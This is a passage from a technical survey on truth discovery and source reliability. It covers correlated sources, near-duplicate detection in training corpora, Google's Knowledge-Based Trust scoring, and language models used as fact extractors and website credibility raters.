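Sources can also share mistakes because they use the same faulty method. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) handles this by measuring how often all the sources in a group make the same true claim, and how often they all make the same false one. It measures these separately because sources may overlap on truths but not on errors, or the reverse.

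Suppose three sources each list 60 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, and all three list a claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand. How much their agreement means depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the three sources | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | (0.6/0.3)³ = 8 | 89% |
| Exact copies | 0.6/0.3 = 2 | 67% |
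| Same truths, independent errors | 0.6/0.3³ = 22 | 96% |
| Same errors, independent truths | 0.6³/0.3 = 0.72 | 42% |

In the last row, unanimous agreement makes the claim less likely to be true than it was before. Correlation can also be negative. If one program reads only the tables on a web page and another reads only the text, a claim should not lose credibility because only one of them finds it.

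Pochampally and colleagues give an example with five programs that extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four of them extract the false statement that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the judge who administered the presidential oath. Treating the programs as independent gives this statement a 0.62 probability of being true. But three of the four use similar extraction rules. Pochampally and colleagues get a probability of 0.37 when they instead measure how often exactly this combination of programs reports true and false statements.

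Unlike methods that use only conflicting claims, this approach needs known answers to measure the correlations. It also needs many measurements because 20 sources form over a million possible groups, although approximations reduce the work. On three real data sets, accounting for correlation improved the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of true claims found, by an average of 5.2 percent over the same method without it. On one of these data sets, a set of book listings, ordinary copy detection had a precision of 0.97 but found only 82 percent of the true claims, partly because it also discounted votes for correct values.

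### Stock prices and flight times

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* tested how much this matters on real websites that answer queries from a database. In July 2011 it collected 16 kinds of figures on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites, and that December it collected times and gates for 1,200 flights from 38 websites. It ignored small differences, such as flight times less than ten minutes apart.

The stock and flight sites disagreed on 70 percent of data items. Ambiguity caused about half of the conflicts, for instance when one site counted takeoff as departure and another counted leaving the gate. Outdated data caused about 20 percent and plain mistakes about 30 percent. Only 70 percent of the correct values had the support of more than half of the sources, and over 10 percent had no more support than a rival value. The average reliability was 0.86 for stock sites and 0.80 for flight sites.

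Some sites named a partner or passed queries to another site, which made copying easy to confirm. Eleven stock sites took their data from one company and had a reliability of 0.92, so copying there did little damage. Among the flight sites, one group of five had a reliability of 0.71, and another group of four had a reliability of only 0.53. Keeping only one site from each group raised the precision of voting from 0.908 to 0.923 for stocks and from 0.864 to 0.927 for flights.

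The study then compared voting with 15 other methods. In the table, "own" means the method estimated source reliability itself from one day's data, and "given" means it received each source's measured reliability on that day. "Month" is the method's average precision over the month using its own estimates.

| Method | Stock, own | Stock, given | Stock, month | Flight, own | Flight, given | Flight, month |
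|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.908 | – | 0.922 | 0.864 | – | 0.887 |
| HUB (adds up votes) | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.925 | 0.857 | 0.939 | 0.885 |
| AVGLOG (average × logarithm) | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.839 | 0.919 | 0.868 |
| Investment | 0.764 | 0.924 | 0.797 | 0.754 | 0.945 | 0.786 |
| POOLEDINVEST (Investment, rescaled per item) | 0.856 | 0.924 | 0.871 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.979 |
| 2-ESTIMATES (claims count against rivals) | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.754 | 0.870 | 0.639 |
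| 3-ESTIMATES (adds difficulty) | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.708 | 0.870 | 0.718 |
| COSINE (similarity to chosen values) | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.791 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| TruthFinder | 0.911 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.793 | 0.957 | 0.818 |
| ACCUPR (ACCU without copy detection) | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.868 | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| POPACCU (popularity of wrong values) | 0.892 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.972 |
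| ACCUSIM (credit for similar values) | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.844 | 0.903 | 0.866 |
| ACCUFORMAT (also allows for rounding) | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.844 | 0.903 | 0.866 |
| ACCUSIMATTR (ACCUSIM, reliability per attribute) | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.833 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| ACCUFORMATATTR (ACCUFORMAT, reliability per attribute) | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.833 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| ACCUCOPY (ACCUFORMAT with copy detection) | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.960 | 0.987 |

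Every method beat voting when it was given the sources' measured reliabilities, but most did worse than voting on the flight data when they had to estimate reliability themselves. TruthFinder, for example, scored 9 points above voting with the measured reliabilities and 7 points below it with its own estimates. Groups of unreliable sites that copied one another dominated the vote, so the methods rated those sites as accurate and marked down the sites that disagreed. The results with measured reliabilities are a best case because those reliabilities came from the same answer key that was used to score the methods.

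ACCUCOPY, which detects copying between sources, was the best method on the flight data and one of the worst on the stock data. On the flight data, it corrected 70 of ACCUFORMATATTR's errors and introduced 10 new ones. On the stock data, it corrected 33 and introduced 136, because it counted figures very close to the truth as wrong and so mistook sites that shared them for copiers. When given the sources' measured reliabilities and the known copiers, it was the best method on both datasets.

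Adding sources did not always help. Most methods did best with only the top five stock sites or the top nine flight sites, and on the stock data the best method only equaled the best single site. The stock answer key came from a vote among five popular financial sites, so it could not reveal errors that most of them shared.

### Near-duplicates in training corpora

The web has too many sources to check every pair for copying, so developers of training corpora compare the texts of documents instead. They do this mainly to avoid wasting training on repeated text, but removing copies also keeps a reprinted claim from counting many times.

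*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a typical process for removing copied text. Removing exact copies reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as pages on separate sites that differ only in their headers, left 9.8 billion, and then cutting repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

The usual tool for near-copies is MinHash. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses these steps:

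1. Cut each document into overlapping runs of five characters, called shingles.
2. Apply 112 hash functions, which turn each shingle into a number, and keep the smallest number from each function. The chance that two documents match on one of these numbers is their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together.
3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight, and consider only pairs of documents that match on an entire band.
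4. Join pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 into clusters, and keep one document from each.

With 14 bands, two documents with similarity s match on at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This is 92 percent for a similarity of 0.8 and 5 percent for 0.5. With eight bands, as in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish texts, the probability at 0.8 falls to 77 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further check that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other.

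Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used this kind of matching on 200,000 news articles and found near-copies of 18.9 percent of them at another outlet. Most of the real copies in a labeled sample were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The detector linked 92 percent of reprints to their originals even after the researchers removed the agency credit and the first line and cut the last 30 percent of the text.

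When three language models each rewrote 200 articles while keeping the facts, the detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals. The typical similarity was about 0.05, because Metales and colleagues compared runs of five words, and a rewrite keeps few of these. "Mount Everest is 29,035 feet tall" and "At 29,035 feet, Everest is the world's highest mountain" share no such run, so a corpus can keep both copies of the outdated figure. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports the same weakness when MinHash compares single claims instead of whole documents. Yet rewording a false claim does not make a model less likely to accept it. When Metales and colleagues asked phi4, a language model, to judge false claims about invented people, it accepted 21 percent after one report, 90 percent after three identical reports and 97 percent after three differently worded ones.

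MinHash can also merge pages that contradict each other. Two 300-word pages that are identical except for one figure for Everest's height share 291 of their 301 different five-word runs, a similarity of 0.97. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently collected page in each cluster, so which height remains depends on the collection date. Developers also do not always want each text to count only once. *Olmo 3* treats a large number of copies as a weak sign of quality, and *FineWeb2* (2025) records how many copies each document had and uses that number to help decide which documents to repeat in training.

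Some newer corpora also compare meaning. *CuraWeb* (2026) runs MinHash and then compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. This can catch paraphrases, but deleting every document above a fixed similarity also removed valuable specialist pages, so *CuraWeb* adds up penalties instead. Embeddings are also hard to use for counting independent support, because Metales and colleagues found that separate reports of an event score nearly as similar to the original as rewrites do. They also tried checking how many of the names in a later report were missing from the earlier one. This check distinguished model-written rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognized only 17 percent of real articles that derived from the same source.

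## Knowledge-Based Trust: scoring websites by the facts they state

Truth discovery programs start from a table of which source gives which value. Web pages don't come in that form, so another program must first extract their claims, and it makes errors too. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (KBT), the method that Dong and colleagues at Google published in 2015, estimates these extraction errors separately from the factual errors on the pages. It then gives each website a score that estimates its source reliability.

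### From web pages to triples

The claims came from the Knowledge Vault, a project to build a database of facts from the whole web, described in *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014). Programs called extractors read each page and record facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate together are called the data item, and the object is its value. The predicates come from a fixed list in Freebase, a large database of hand-checked facts, where each subject also has an identifier.

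An extractor has to find the words that express a fact, then decide which Freebase entity they refer to and which predicate they express. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, an extractor might look for the pattern "A, the president of B" and conclude that A has the nationality of B, which is wrong when B is a company.

These failures were very common. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, a 2014 paper on an earlier version with 12 extractors, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues checked 25 false triples by hand. In eleven, the extractor misidentified the words that made up the fact, for example by taking part of an album's title for the artist. Eleven named the wrong entity, such as the novel *Les Misérables* instead of the Broadway show, and five had the wrong predicate. Some triples had more than one of these errors. Only one was a false claim the page actually made.

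About 30 percent of all extracted triples were correct when checked against Freebase, and accuracy ranged from 9 to 78 percent across extractors. If an extractor were 30 percent accurate, an error-free website would therefore appear to be 70 percent wrong. On the same page, the accuracy of the best and worst extractors differed by 32 percentage points on average, so a site's apparent reliability depended heavily on which extractor was used.

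A triple extracted from many pages can still be false, because an extractor can repeat the same mistake across the web. Of the triples that each came from about 1,000 combinations of page and extractor, only 75 percent were true. Agreement between extractors was better evidence that a triple was true. For the same number of combinations, triples found by at least eight extractors had an accuracy about 70 percent higher than triples found by only one.

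### Obama's nationality on eight pages

The 2014 paper treated every combination of an extractor and a page as a separate source and then applied ordinary truth discovery. In the 2015 paper, Dong and colleagues call this the single-layer model and show its weakness with an example. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Five extractors read the eight pages as follows:

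| Page | What it states | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | nothing | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
| 8 | nothing | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

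USA and Kenya each appear 12 times, so a plain count is a tie. Page 1 also looks unreliable, although its only apparent error is a misreading by E5.

The multi-layer model resolves this with two layers of unknowns. The first is whether a page really states a given triple, and the second is which value is true. For the first layer, each extractor has two error rates. R, its recall, is the probability that it extracts a triple that the page states. Q is the probability that it extracts a triple that the page does not state. If the extractors err independently, each contributes one of two votes on whether the page states the triple:

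vote of an extractor that finds the triple = ln (R / Q)

vote of an extractor that does not = ln ((1 − R) / (1 − Q))

| Extractor | R | Q | Vote if it finds the triple | Vote if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| E2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| E3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| E4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| E5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

E1 rarely misses a triple, so when it doesn't extract one, that is strong evidence that the triple is not on the page. E2 misses half of the triples on a page, so a missing extraction is little evidence of absence, but it seldom extracts a triple that isn't there. E5 is as likely to extract a triple that is absent as one that is present, so its output has no effect on the model's estimate.

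On page 1, four extractors find USA and their votes total 11.7, so the page almost certainly states it. On page 6, only E4 finds USA and the total is −9.4, so the model treats this as a misreading. The least clear case is page 7, where E3 and E5 both find Kenya. The total is about −2.65, which gives a probability of only 7 percent that the page states it.

That leaves four pages supporting USA and two supporting Kenya. The second layer applies ACCU, the reliability-weighted voting formula described earlier, to pages instead of extractions. If every page has a reliability of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong values, the probability is 99.5 percent for USA and 0.4 percent for Kenya.

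The example assumes that the extractors' error rates are already known. With the program's default settings, which treat all extractors alike, the same calculation still gives USA about 94 percent in the first round. So most of the improvement in this example comes from no longer counting five readings of page 5 as five separate sources for Kenya.

### Estimating pages, facts and extractors in turn

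In practice nobody knows the error rates, so the program starts with a reliability of 0.8 for every source, R = 0.8 and Q = 0.2, and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each page states each triple, using the extractors' votes.
2. Estimate the probability that each value is true. Each source's ACCU vote counts in proportion to the probability that the source really states the value.
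3. Re-estimate each source's reliability.
4. Re-estimate each extractor's precision and recall from the triples that the pages probably state, and calculate Q from these.

The third step produces the KBT score:

reliability of source = Σ P(source states triple) × P(triple is true) / Σ P(source states triple)

Both sums include every triple that any extractor found in the source. A triple that is probably a misreading has a small weight in both, so it hardly affects the score.

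From the third round on, the program also uses its estimate of the facts to revise the first step. For a site with a reliability of 0.9, it sets the prior probability that the site states a given triple to 0.9 if the triple is true and 0.1 if it is false. This improved the calibration of the probabilities, but it also makes the program more likely to attribute a generally reliable site's real mistake to the extractor. The prior odds are 81 times lower for a false triple than for a true one, so the extractors' combined vote has to be 4.4 higher to establish that the site states it. That is nearly the full vote of the best extractor in the example.

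The model also treats extractors as independent, although many of the Knowledge Vault's extractors used the same component to match names to Freebase entities. If that component confuses two people with the same name, several extractors will make the same error, and the model will attribute it to the page.

### Merging small sources and splitting large ones

The extractors found fewer than five triples on 74 percent of pages, which is too few to judge a page's reliability, while 15 websites each contributed more than 100 million triples, which slowed the computation. Dong and colleagues therefore let the size of a source vary. The smallest unit is one predicate on one page, such as birth dates on a single biography page. If a unit has fewer than five triples, the program merges it with the same predicate on the site's other pages, and if the result is still too small, with the rest of the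 site. It randomly splits units of more than 10,000 triples into smaller ones.

Suppose a site has 1,000 pages, each with one triple and a different predicate, and each source must have between 5 and 500 triples. Grouping the triples by predicate still leaves only one in each source, so the program merges the whole site into one source. That source has 1,000 triples, which is over the limit, so the program splits it into two sources of 500.

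Splitting halved the total running time. Merging gives small pages a usable score, but only by assuming that they resemble the rest of the site. That assumption is reasonable for a site that one organization fills from a database, but much less so for a forum, where each page can have different authors.

### How much the second layer helped

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had collected from more than two billion pages. They ran each version twice, once with default starting values and once with starting values based on how many of a source's or extractor's triples matched Freebase.

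In the table, squared error is the average squared difference between a triple's predicted probability and its label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The precision–recall area measures how well the probabilities rank true triples above false ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.115 for a random one, because 11.5 percent of the labeled triples were true. Coverage is the share of triples for which the program could compute a probability.

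| Version | Starting values | Squared error | Precision–recall area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Default | 0.131 | 0.454 | 0.952 |
| Multi-layer | Default | 0.105 | 0.439 | 0.849 |
| Multi-layer, merging and splitting | Default | 0.090 | 0.449 | 0.939 |
| Single-layer | Freebase | 0.063 | 0.630 | 0.953 |
| Multi-layer | Freebase | 0.054 | 0.693 | 0.864 |
| Multi-layer, merging and splitting | Freebase | 0.059 | 0.631 | 0.955 |

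Starting from known facts in Freebase helped much more than adding the second layer. It raised the single-layer model's area under the precision–recall curve by 0.176, and the second layer then added at most 0.063. With default starting values, the multi-layer model had a lower squared error than the single-layer model but ranked triples slightly worse. Its error was still large. Giving every labeled triple a probability of 11.5 percent would produce a squared error of about 0.102, and of the three versions without Freebase, only the one with merging and splitting had a lower error.

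Freebase probably helps less than the table suggests, because the same labels were used to set the starting values and to score the results. If a page has only one labeled triple, its starting reliability is 1 or 0, which reveals that triple's label. Dong and colleagues noted this kind of overfitting with finely divided sources in their 2014 paper. Starting from all the Freebase labels raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.499 to 0.589, but starting from a tenth of them raised it only to 0.511. After their other improvements, such as dropping the least accurate sources, Freebase added only 0.005.

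### What counted as true

Nobody could check billions of triples by hand, so Dong and colleagues labeled them by rule. They labeled a triple true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase had only other values for the same data item. If Freebase had no value for the item, they left the triple out of the test. They call this rule the local closed-world assumption. They also labeled 560 million triples false because their values were impossible, such as a weight of more than 1,000 pounds for an athlete.

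These rules left more than half of the 2.8 billion triples unlabeled. The unlabeled triples concern data items for which Freebase had no value, and these are the items for which a reliability estimate would be most useful. Over 40 percent of the labeled triples were impossible, which makes them better evidence about the extractors than about the websites.

The rule also marks some correct triples as false. The 2014 paper examined 20 triples labelled false that the program had given a probability of 1. Ten were correct or defensible: five were true values missing from Freebase, and five were more specific or more general than the Freebase value, such as "New York City" instead of "USA". Eight were real extraction errors, one was a case where Freebase itself was wrong, and one was hard to judge. The measured precision of the highest-probability predictions is therefore too low.

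The opposite mistake, a false statement labeled true, is harder to find. It happens when Freebase and a website share an error, and the site gets credit for it. Checking a sample of apparent false positives can't reveal these cases, because the program and Freebase both count the statement as true. When its starting values come from Freebase, a KBT score partly measures how well a site agrees with that one reference work.

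### Trustworthy sites and popular sites

The program scored only pages and websites from which it estimated it had correctly extracted at least five triples. This left 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, or about 6 percent of the pages and 22 percent of the sites. The most common site score was around 0.8, and 52 percent of the sites scored higher. Since 0.8 is also the default starting value, some sites in this peak may have had too little evidence to move their scores.

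For 2,000 randomly chosen sites, KBT was almost unrelated to PageRank. Dong and colleagues sampled 100 sites with a KBT above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each by hand. They counted a site as trustworthy if at least nine triples were correct, at least nine appeared on the site, at least nine concerned its main topic, and the facts were not mostly trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, and only 20 of these had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the other 15 failed because of incorrect facts; 12 had too many trivial facts, two were off topic and two had extraction errors, with one site failing on two counts.

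This is good evidence that sites with a high KBT state correct facts, including sites that few others link to. It is weaker evidence that KBT can tell good sites from bad ones, because there was no matching sample of sites with low or average scores. The only such comparison involved 15 popular gossip sites. Fourteen of them were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by KBT. But 52 percent of sites scored above 0.8, so a site in the bottom half could still have a score close to 0.8. Forums often scored low as well. One answer on Yahoo's question site said that Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, was from New Zealand.

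### What the score leaves out

A website can get a high score for facts that nobody would visit it to learn. For example, a site about Hindi films may yield thousands of triples stating that a film's language is Hindi. From a directory of South American businesses, the extractors may mainly collect facts about which cities belong to which countries, in which case the directory's score doesn't measure whether the businesses' addresses are right. Dong and colleagues suggest giving less weight to very common triples and ignoring those outside a site's main topic, but the published scores don't include either change.

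The scores don't account for copying between pages either, because comparing every pair of pages was impractical. Shared mistakes would also have been misleading evidence of copying, because one extractor can make the same error on two unrelated pages.

Much of what a website states cannot become a triple. The 2013 data used about 4,500 predicates, most of them simple attributes such as birthplace or release year. None of them obviously fits "Antibiotics do not cure colds" or an explanation of why a bank failed. A health site could therefore get a high score for correctly stating the birthplaces of famous doctors even if its medical advice was wrong. If that score determined how much a language model learned from the site, the model would learn the wrong advice too.

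### What became of the method

When the paper appeared, some news sites reported that Google would soon rank search results by the number of errors on a page. A Google spokesperson told Computerworld that the work was research and that the company had no specific plans to use it in its products. Critics also doubted that KBT would work well in a search engine. Tim Farley, a software engineer who builds tools against misinformation, said in the Communications of the ACM article *True or False?* that people who optimize websites for search would do whatever raised their clients' rankings. With KBT, one simple way to do that would be to add many easy facts.

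Google later described a different approach. In 2019 Danny Sullivan, a spokesman for Google Search, wrote that machines can't tell whether content is accurate and that Google relies instead on signals of relevance and authority, according to the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. In an explanation of its ranking, Google also wrote that it often can't tell from a page's words alone whether something is incorrect, and gave links from good pages as an example of a signal. By 2024 Sullivan was less categorical, saying that Google has systems that try to detect reliable information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information*. Sullivan did not explain how these systems work, so it is unclear whether they resemble KBT.

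*Generations of Knowledge Graphs* (Dong, 2023), by the paper's lead author, lists knowledge fusion, the wider problem of reconciling extracted facts, among the techniques that industry had not widely adopted. It gives a more fundamental reason for this, which is that companies mostly build their databases from a few authoritative sources that seldom conflict, and few combine facts from very many websites. The Knowledge Vault had also yielded less than its builders hoped. It produced 100 million triples with a confidence above 90 percent, 94 million of them from pages with a regular layout, such as film databases. Freebase had 637 million triples at the time, and Google's own commercial database had 18 billion.

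Unlike the databases that Dong describes, a training corpus combines text from millions of websites, and its developers can't limit themselves to a few authoritative ones. The need for Knowledge-Based Trust that was missing in 2015 may therefore exist now, if extraction has become good enough.

### Language models as extractors

Language models have removed much of the original coverage limit. *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly small model, Llama-3-8B, to extract facts from Wikipedia, paper abstracts and a 3 percent sample of the web pages in Dolma, a training corpus. The 35 million passages in the web sample yielded 414 million triples between entities, or about 12 per passage. The model was not restricted to a fixed list of predicates.

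The model also extracted events, which are short statements of, for example, what someone did and when. In one test, a model of the same size answered multiple-choice questions about the web passages. It got 56 percent right without seeing the passage, 77 percent with the triples between entities, 95 percent with the event triples and 97 percent with the full passage. In this test, entity triples, the kind that KBT uses, gave only about half the improvement that the full passage did.

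The new extractors also make far fewer mistakes. Another language model checked the triples between entities against the web text, judged 95.7 percent of them correct, and estimated that they covered 84.6 percent of such facts in the text. Other checks gave fairly similar results. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found problems in 2.4 percent of 6,014 triples extracted by a language model, and only 0.65 percent had no basis in the text. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) manually audited 64 relations and found that distorted or overly general statements were more common than invented ones.

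Even a small extraction error rate can be large compared with the error rate of a good website. If a site has a reliability of 0.97 and the extractor misreads 4.3 percent of its claims, about 7 percent of the extracted triples will be false, and the extractor will have caused 60 percent of those errors. Telling a very good site from a fairly good one therefore still requires separating the two kinds of error, as the multi-layer model does.

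Unlike the older extractors, a language model can also make the error of correcting a page from memory. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested the reverse task, in which models turn triples into sentences. Altered facts lowered the models' faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. But when a triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, one model wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value. An extractor that did this would hide a website's mistakes and raise the site's score. Several extractors built on similar models might all make the same correction, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

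The harder problem now is recognizing when two claims concern the same data item. Freebase's fixed identifiers and predicates did this automatically, but a model without a fixed vocabulary may record "born in" for one page and "native of" for another. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict a given fact. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample. On a separate test set, the best automatic system ranked a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

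Some apparent contradictions disappear once a claim includes its context. *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the triple with six parts: entity, attribute, time, scope, value and unit. Two figures for Tesla's annual sales in Germany, 200,000 and 250,000, then don't conflict if they refer to different years. The same approach could distinguish Everest's height with its snow cap from its height without it.

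Computing time is also a limit, though perhaps not a decisive one. Bai and colleagues needed 52,300 GPU hours for their web sample, including sorting entities and events into types. At that speed, processing ten passages from each of the 26 million websites in Google's 2015 data would take about 390,000 GPU hours. Ten passages per site might provide enough facts to score many sites, but only if other sites cover the same data items.

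Current systems avoid this problem by working on one question or document at a time. For each cell of a user-requested table, DataRecycle retrieves up to 20 web search results. *AutoVerifier* (2026) extracts the claims from a document, looks for related work, and gives more weight to agreement between independent sources. Both can find evidence about a particular claim, but neither scores the reliability of every site in a corpus.

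## Scoring a training corpus and weighting its documents

Weighting a corpus by reliability requires a score for most of its websites. Knowledge-Based Trust derived such scores from extracted facts, but no public set seems to exist for a current web crawl. Developers would have to start with expert ratings of a few thousand sites, mainly news outlets, and programs that estimate ratings for the rest.

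### Expert ratings

Researchers often use a collection that scores 11,520 websites from 0 to 1 by merging ratings from six sources, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which both employ professional fact-checkers. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset for predicting these scores, notes that the six sources judge several things, such as trust, reliability, bias and transparency. The score is therefore closer to a measure of reputation than to the share of a site's claims that are correct. A site could lose points for political bias without stating anything false.

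Open lists are smaller and consist mostly of sites judged to have problems. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) lists 2,672 sites, and all but eight are in categories such as fake, conspiracy, unreliable or mixed. The category determines at least half of a site's score, while popularity and the age of the web address count a little. Age is a poor warning sign, because half of the sites with a known registration date were at least 14 years old, and a buyer can acquire an old address along with its reputation. Google's database of fact-checks had entries for only 67 of the sites, so the scores are mostly not based on counts of errors. Loth and colleagues warn users to treat a missing site as unknown, not as reliable.

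The monthly web snapshots in *CrediBench* contain 45 to 51 million sites, so the expert collection covers about one in 4,000. Its share of the text is probably larger, because big sites contribute many pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1 percent of the sites in OpenWebText, a corpus of pages popular on Reddit, supplied 75 percent of the documents, and that the largest were mostly British and American news sites. But many popular misconceptions probably spread through recipe blogs, forums and hobby pages, which hardly anyone rates.

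### Predicting ratings from links and text

Kondrup and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the expert scores of sites left out of training. Some networks used the text of a few pages from each site. Others used the hyperlinks between sites, describing each site by combining information about its neighbors up to three links away. The table gives the average error for December 2024, on a scale from 0 to 1.

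| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Giving every site the mean score | 0.167 |
| Asking GPT-5-mini about the site's address | 0.162 |
| The same, with web search | 0.158 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

The best version's error is 36 percent lower than the error from giving every site the mean score. This may be enough to separate a major newspaper from a hoax site, but not a site that deserves 0.75 from one that deserves 0.85. The networks also learn only which links and kinds of writing go together with a good reputation, without checking any claims.

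Kondrup and colleagues also report 85 percent accuracy at sorting sites into credible and not credible, but this figure mostly doesn't measure how well the method detects factual errors. Well over 90 percent of the labels came from lists made for detecting phishing sites, which imitate other sites to steal passwords. A network trained only on the misinformation labels was 47 percent accurate on the full test set, below the 53 percent achieved by always giving the same answer.

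Scores that depend on links also go out of date quickly. A links-only network trained on October's web was correct for 73 percent of sites that month and 47.5 percent in November, while one that also used text stayed at about 81 percent. A training corpus can span many years of crawls, so each page should ideally have a score from when it was collected. New sites have few links, and the *CrediBench* program drops sites with fewer than three links.

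A reliability score based on a passage's text can easily reflect style as well as correctness. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to rate the reliability of any passage. To get enough low-scoring examples, they damaged articles and labeled each one with its source's rating multiplied by the share of its information that language models judged recoverable. An article from a source rated 0.9 gets a label of 0.45 if its numbers are wrong, 0.50 if some of its words are out of order and 0.56 if its words have lost their endings. Chandra and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that bad writing on the web tends to go with unreliable content. But a model trained on these labels could still mark down a correct page by someone who writes in a dialect or a second language.

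### Language models as raters

The simplest way to cover more sites is to ask a language model to rate each one. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites, giving them only the sites' addresses. The average correlation was 0.50 between a model's rankings and those of the human experts, but 0.79 between the rankings of two models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement between models about a site is therefore not independent evidence, probably because the models learned from much the same text, and averaging their ratings would keep the errors they share.

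Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41 percent, were rated by all nine models. Within each company's family, the larger models more often labeled a site as unknown to them, and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. In *CrediBench*, GPT-5-mini declined to rate 19 percent of sites without web search and about 6 percent with it.

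A model may rate an unknown site low simply because it has no information about the site. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, give the example of gooddaytemple.com, which Llama 3.3 rated low because it had no information that the site was reputable. MBFC also rates the site low, but the same reasoning would count against any small or new site. Llama 3.3 rated witneygazette.com medium and mentioned its narrow local scope, while MBFC rates it high. Gemma 3 rated gooddaytemple.com medium after inventing a California food charity that supposedly ran it. These are single examples, so they don't show how common either behavior is. If models often mark down unknown sites, weighting documents by their ratings would mostly reduce the influence of local papers and specialist pages.

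Eldifrawi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 check articles without showing it which site they came from. The model compared each article with Google search results and looked for bias, propaganda and misleading titles. A decision tree then combined the results into a site rating of low, medium or high, giving more weight to recent articles. On 60 sites with articles newer than the model, these ratings matched MBFC's 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-5.5, which relied on what it had learned about the sites in training.

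Of the methods here, this one comes closest to measuring correctness, but it requires many fact-checks. In a wider test, all of its mistakes involved sites with fewer than eight articles. For example, it rated Fox News high, where MBFC rates it low, because it had only one article from the site, which was accurate and neutral. Checking eight articles from each of 45 million sites would require 360 million fact-checks.

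All of these methods depend on someone's judgment of which outlets deserve trust. Yang and Menczer found that all nine models favored liberal outlets by default, compared with the experts, and that telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings toward that side's outlets. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compare models' ratings of 47 outlets with those of both experts and survey respondents from different political camps, which can show whose views a model's ratings resemble. The expert services agree well with one another, with Eldifrawi and colleagues citing a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC and NewsGuard, but two services with similar standards could also share a bias. If developers weight a corpus by such ratings, the raters' judgment affects every model trained on it, and users cannot see how.

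### How a weight changes what a model learns

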